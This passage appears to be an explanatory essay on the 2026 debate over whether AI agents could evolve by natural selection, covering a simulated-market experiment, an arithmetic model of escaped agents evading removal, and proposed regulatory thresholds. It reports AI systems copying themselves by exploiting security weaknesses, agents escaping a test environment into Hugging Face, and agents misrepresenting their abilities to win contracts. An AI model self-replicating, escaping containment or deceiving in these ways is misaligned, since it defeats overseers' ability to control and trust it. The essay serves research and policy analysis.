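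Boudry thinks that when language models deceive, they mostly reproduce patterns from human writing. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations and to pass on their deceptiveness. He argues that deception currently lowers a model's fitness, because developers retrain models that show it. That holds only for deception they detect, and retraining can favour variants whose deception the tests miss.

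### The reply, and whether control has to be perfect

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle. They think regulators should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, since the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society. They also argue that developers can increasingly test only how complex systems behave, not how they work inside, so rare catastrophic failures may go unnoticed.

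Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also selected on behaviour and appearance for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But breeders usually saw a dog in the conditions where its behaviour mattered. Developers often test an agent in one setting and use it in another, as Ofria at first did with his digital organisms.

Boudry objects to the precautionary principle because it covers the risks of a new technology but not the harm of doing without it. He cites the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, even though COVID itself caused far more of them. He grants that a narrower principle might apply to catastrophic and irreversible risks, which are the kind the reply is about.

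In their reply, Müller and colleagues support their claim that the threat is near by citing tests in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting or copied themselves by exploiting security weaknesses. They acknowledge that this isn't yet a result of evolution, but say that it makes an ecosystem setting possible. They call the copying by Air and colleagues' models unauthorised, which is misleading because the models were following instructions.

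Both sides support banning the release of self-replicating agents, but they disagree about what would happen if some escaped. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, but this is only modestly reassuring, since smallpox killed people for centuries without wiping out humanity.

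The April paper claims that control will select for evasion unless it is 100% effective. Imperfect control does favor copies that evade it, but it can still succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 escaped agents each make five copies and then stop running. If defenders remove 90% of the copies, each agent leaves half a successor on average. The population halves every generation and makes about 10,000 copies in all before it dies out. If one copy in 100,000 can evade removal, the chance that such a copy appears before then is about 10%.

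If defenders remove only 70% of the copies, each agent leaves an average of 1.5 successors. The population then grows, and a copy that can evade removal will almost certainly appear eventually. Defenders therefore have to keep the average well below one successor per agent, but they don't have to catch every copy. Their task is harder if agents choose how their successors differ from them. If one copy in 1,000 could then evade removal, about ten such copies would appear even when defenders removed 90% of the rest.

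### Selection in a simulated market

The PNAS exchange contains no new experiments, but Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) reported one in October in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They put 20 agents at a time in a market for 25 rounds, and each agent solved one arithmetic problem per round. For each problem, the agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

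Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, it paid 1 unit per token it wrote and no fine for wrong answers. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the system removed it and picked one of the five most profitable survivors as a parent. Claude then rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation" for the new agent, without being told what the market rewarded.

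The agents had no access to the payment rule either. They received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't plan to do well in the market. Copies inherited only the prompts. In a neutral version without payments, the system replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents.

An agent broke even at 80% accuracy in the market with fines, and at 100 tokens per answer in the market with token charges. At their average performance, the first agents would have gone bankrupt after about five rounds in either market.

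| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

These are averages over ten runs of each version. In the market with fines, the prompts that spread told the agent to work step by step and check its calculations. In the market with token charges, the prompts that spread, such as "You are a silent calculator", forbade any working. Accuracy collapsed in that market, although the rules didn't penalise correct answers. The model needs to write out its working to get such problems right, so selection for short answers also produced wrong ones. Even so, the average agent in the last round used 160 tokens and lost money.

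Accuracy and token use also tended to rise in the neutral runs, the control without selection, perhaps because Claude makes prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. With only ten runs, these rises could be due to chance. But they mean that the whole rise in accuracy in the market with fines can't be attributed to selection, and Pilgrim and colleagues don't attribute any of the rise in token use there to selection. The fall in both measures under token charges is much clearer evidence of selection, because it went against the neutral trend.

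The agents' ancestry supports the same conclusion. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all the final agents descended from one founding prompt. This happened in none of the neutral runs, where an average of nearly seven founding lines survived, although the system replaced agents about as often as in the runs with charges.

Pilgrim and colleagues compare the useless agents that were cheap to run to the selfish AI systems that Hendrycks described. The comparison seems weak, because these agents didn't take anything from each other, resist removal or copy themselves. They were paid for answers that nobody checked, and the prompts that made them cheap to run became common. This is closer to the failures in breeder settings, where the rule rewards something other than what its designer wants.

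The experiment gives each side of the PNAS dispute some support. A harmful trait spread without any person or agent choosing it, as Müller and his co-authors would expect. But people wrote the rules for paying and replacing agents, and a different payment rule produced accurate agents, which fits Boudry's view. Pilgrim and colleagues liken the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. The experiment was a breeder setting with an automatic rule in place of a human breeder, and it tested one model on one kind of task.

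The choice of model can matter as much as the rule. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), in which the more successful half of the agents survived each generation and advised the agents that replaced the rest. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed inconsistently with Gemini 1.5 and decreased with GPT-4o. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying and colleagues had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions between rounds. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, and this won them more contracts. This is closer to the evidence Boudry asks for, but the agents changed individually, so it doesn't show deceptive lineages displacing honest ones.

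### What to look for in deployed agents

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, agree that the breeder and ecosystem settings differ, but object that regulators can't act on the distinction until someone makes it measurable. They propose assessing five properties of a system:

- whether it can start new copies by itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
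- whether it has a way to produce variation
- whether rewards, markets or survival favour some variants
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots

The proposed rules would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing what each version inherited, and to make every version revocable. They would also forbid agents to rent cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision.

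These proposals make the distinction easier to check, but most are yes-or-no conditions, not thresholds. The calculation about escaped agents suggests that regulators could add a threshold for the average number of working copies an agent starts without human approval. If that average stays below one, the population of such agents shrinks unless people add to it.

Four questions cover much of the same ground. The answers for the last two columns describe typical arrangements, and particular agents may differ.

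| Question | Tierra | Simulated market | Agent on a company's servers | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for a copy? | Ray, who supplied the computer | The researchers | The company or its customer | Each user |
| Who can stop it? | Ray | The researchers | The company | Each user, but only their own copy |
| Are changes inherited? | Yes, in the genome | Yes, in the prompt | Only if a later version receives the changed prompt, notes, tools or weights | Yes, if users share modified versions |
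| Do copies compete? | For memory and processor time | For places in the population | For customers and computing budgets | For users and their hardware |

The person who pays for a copy can usually stop it by not paying. This check disappears if an agent earns money and rents its own computer. Models did relatively well at both tasks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, so payment may be a weaker barrier than it seems.

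An operator also can't shut down an agent or its copies without knowing where they are. In a comment on Boudry's essay, a reader cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An escape like this isn't by itself evidence of evolution.

Lineage records would show whether copies inherit changes. If an agent loses its notes when a task ends, selection cannot act on those notes, however many copies are running.

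An operator could test for selection by comparing how quickly variants replace each other with how quickly they would under random replacement, as Pilgrim and colleagues did with their neutral runs. If one prompt's descendants take over much faster than they would by chance, something is favouring them, and the operator can then check whether the cause is the quality of their work or just their cost.
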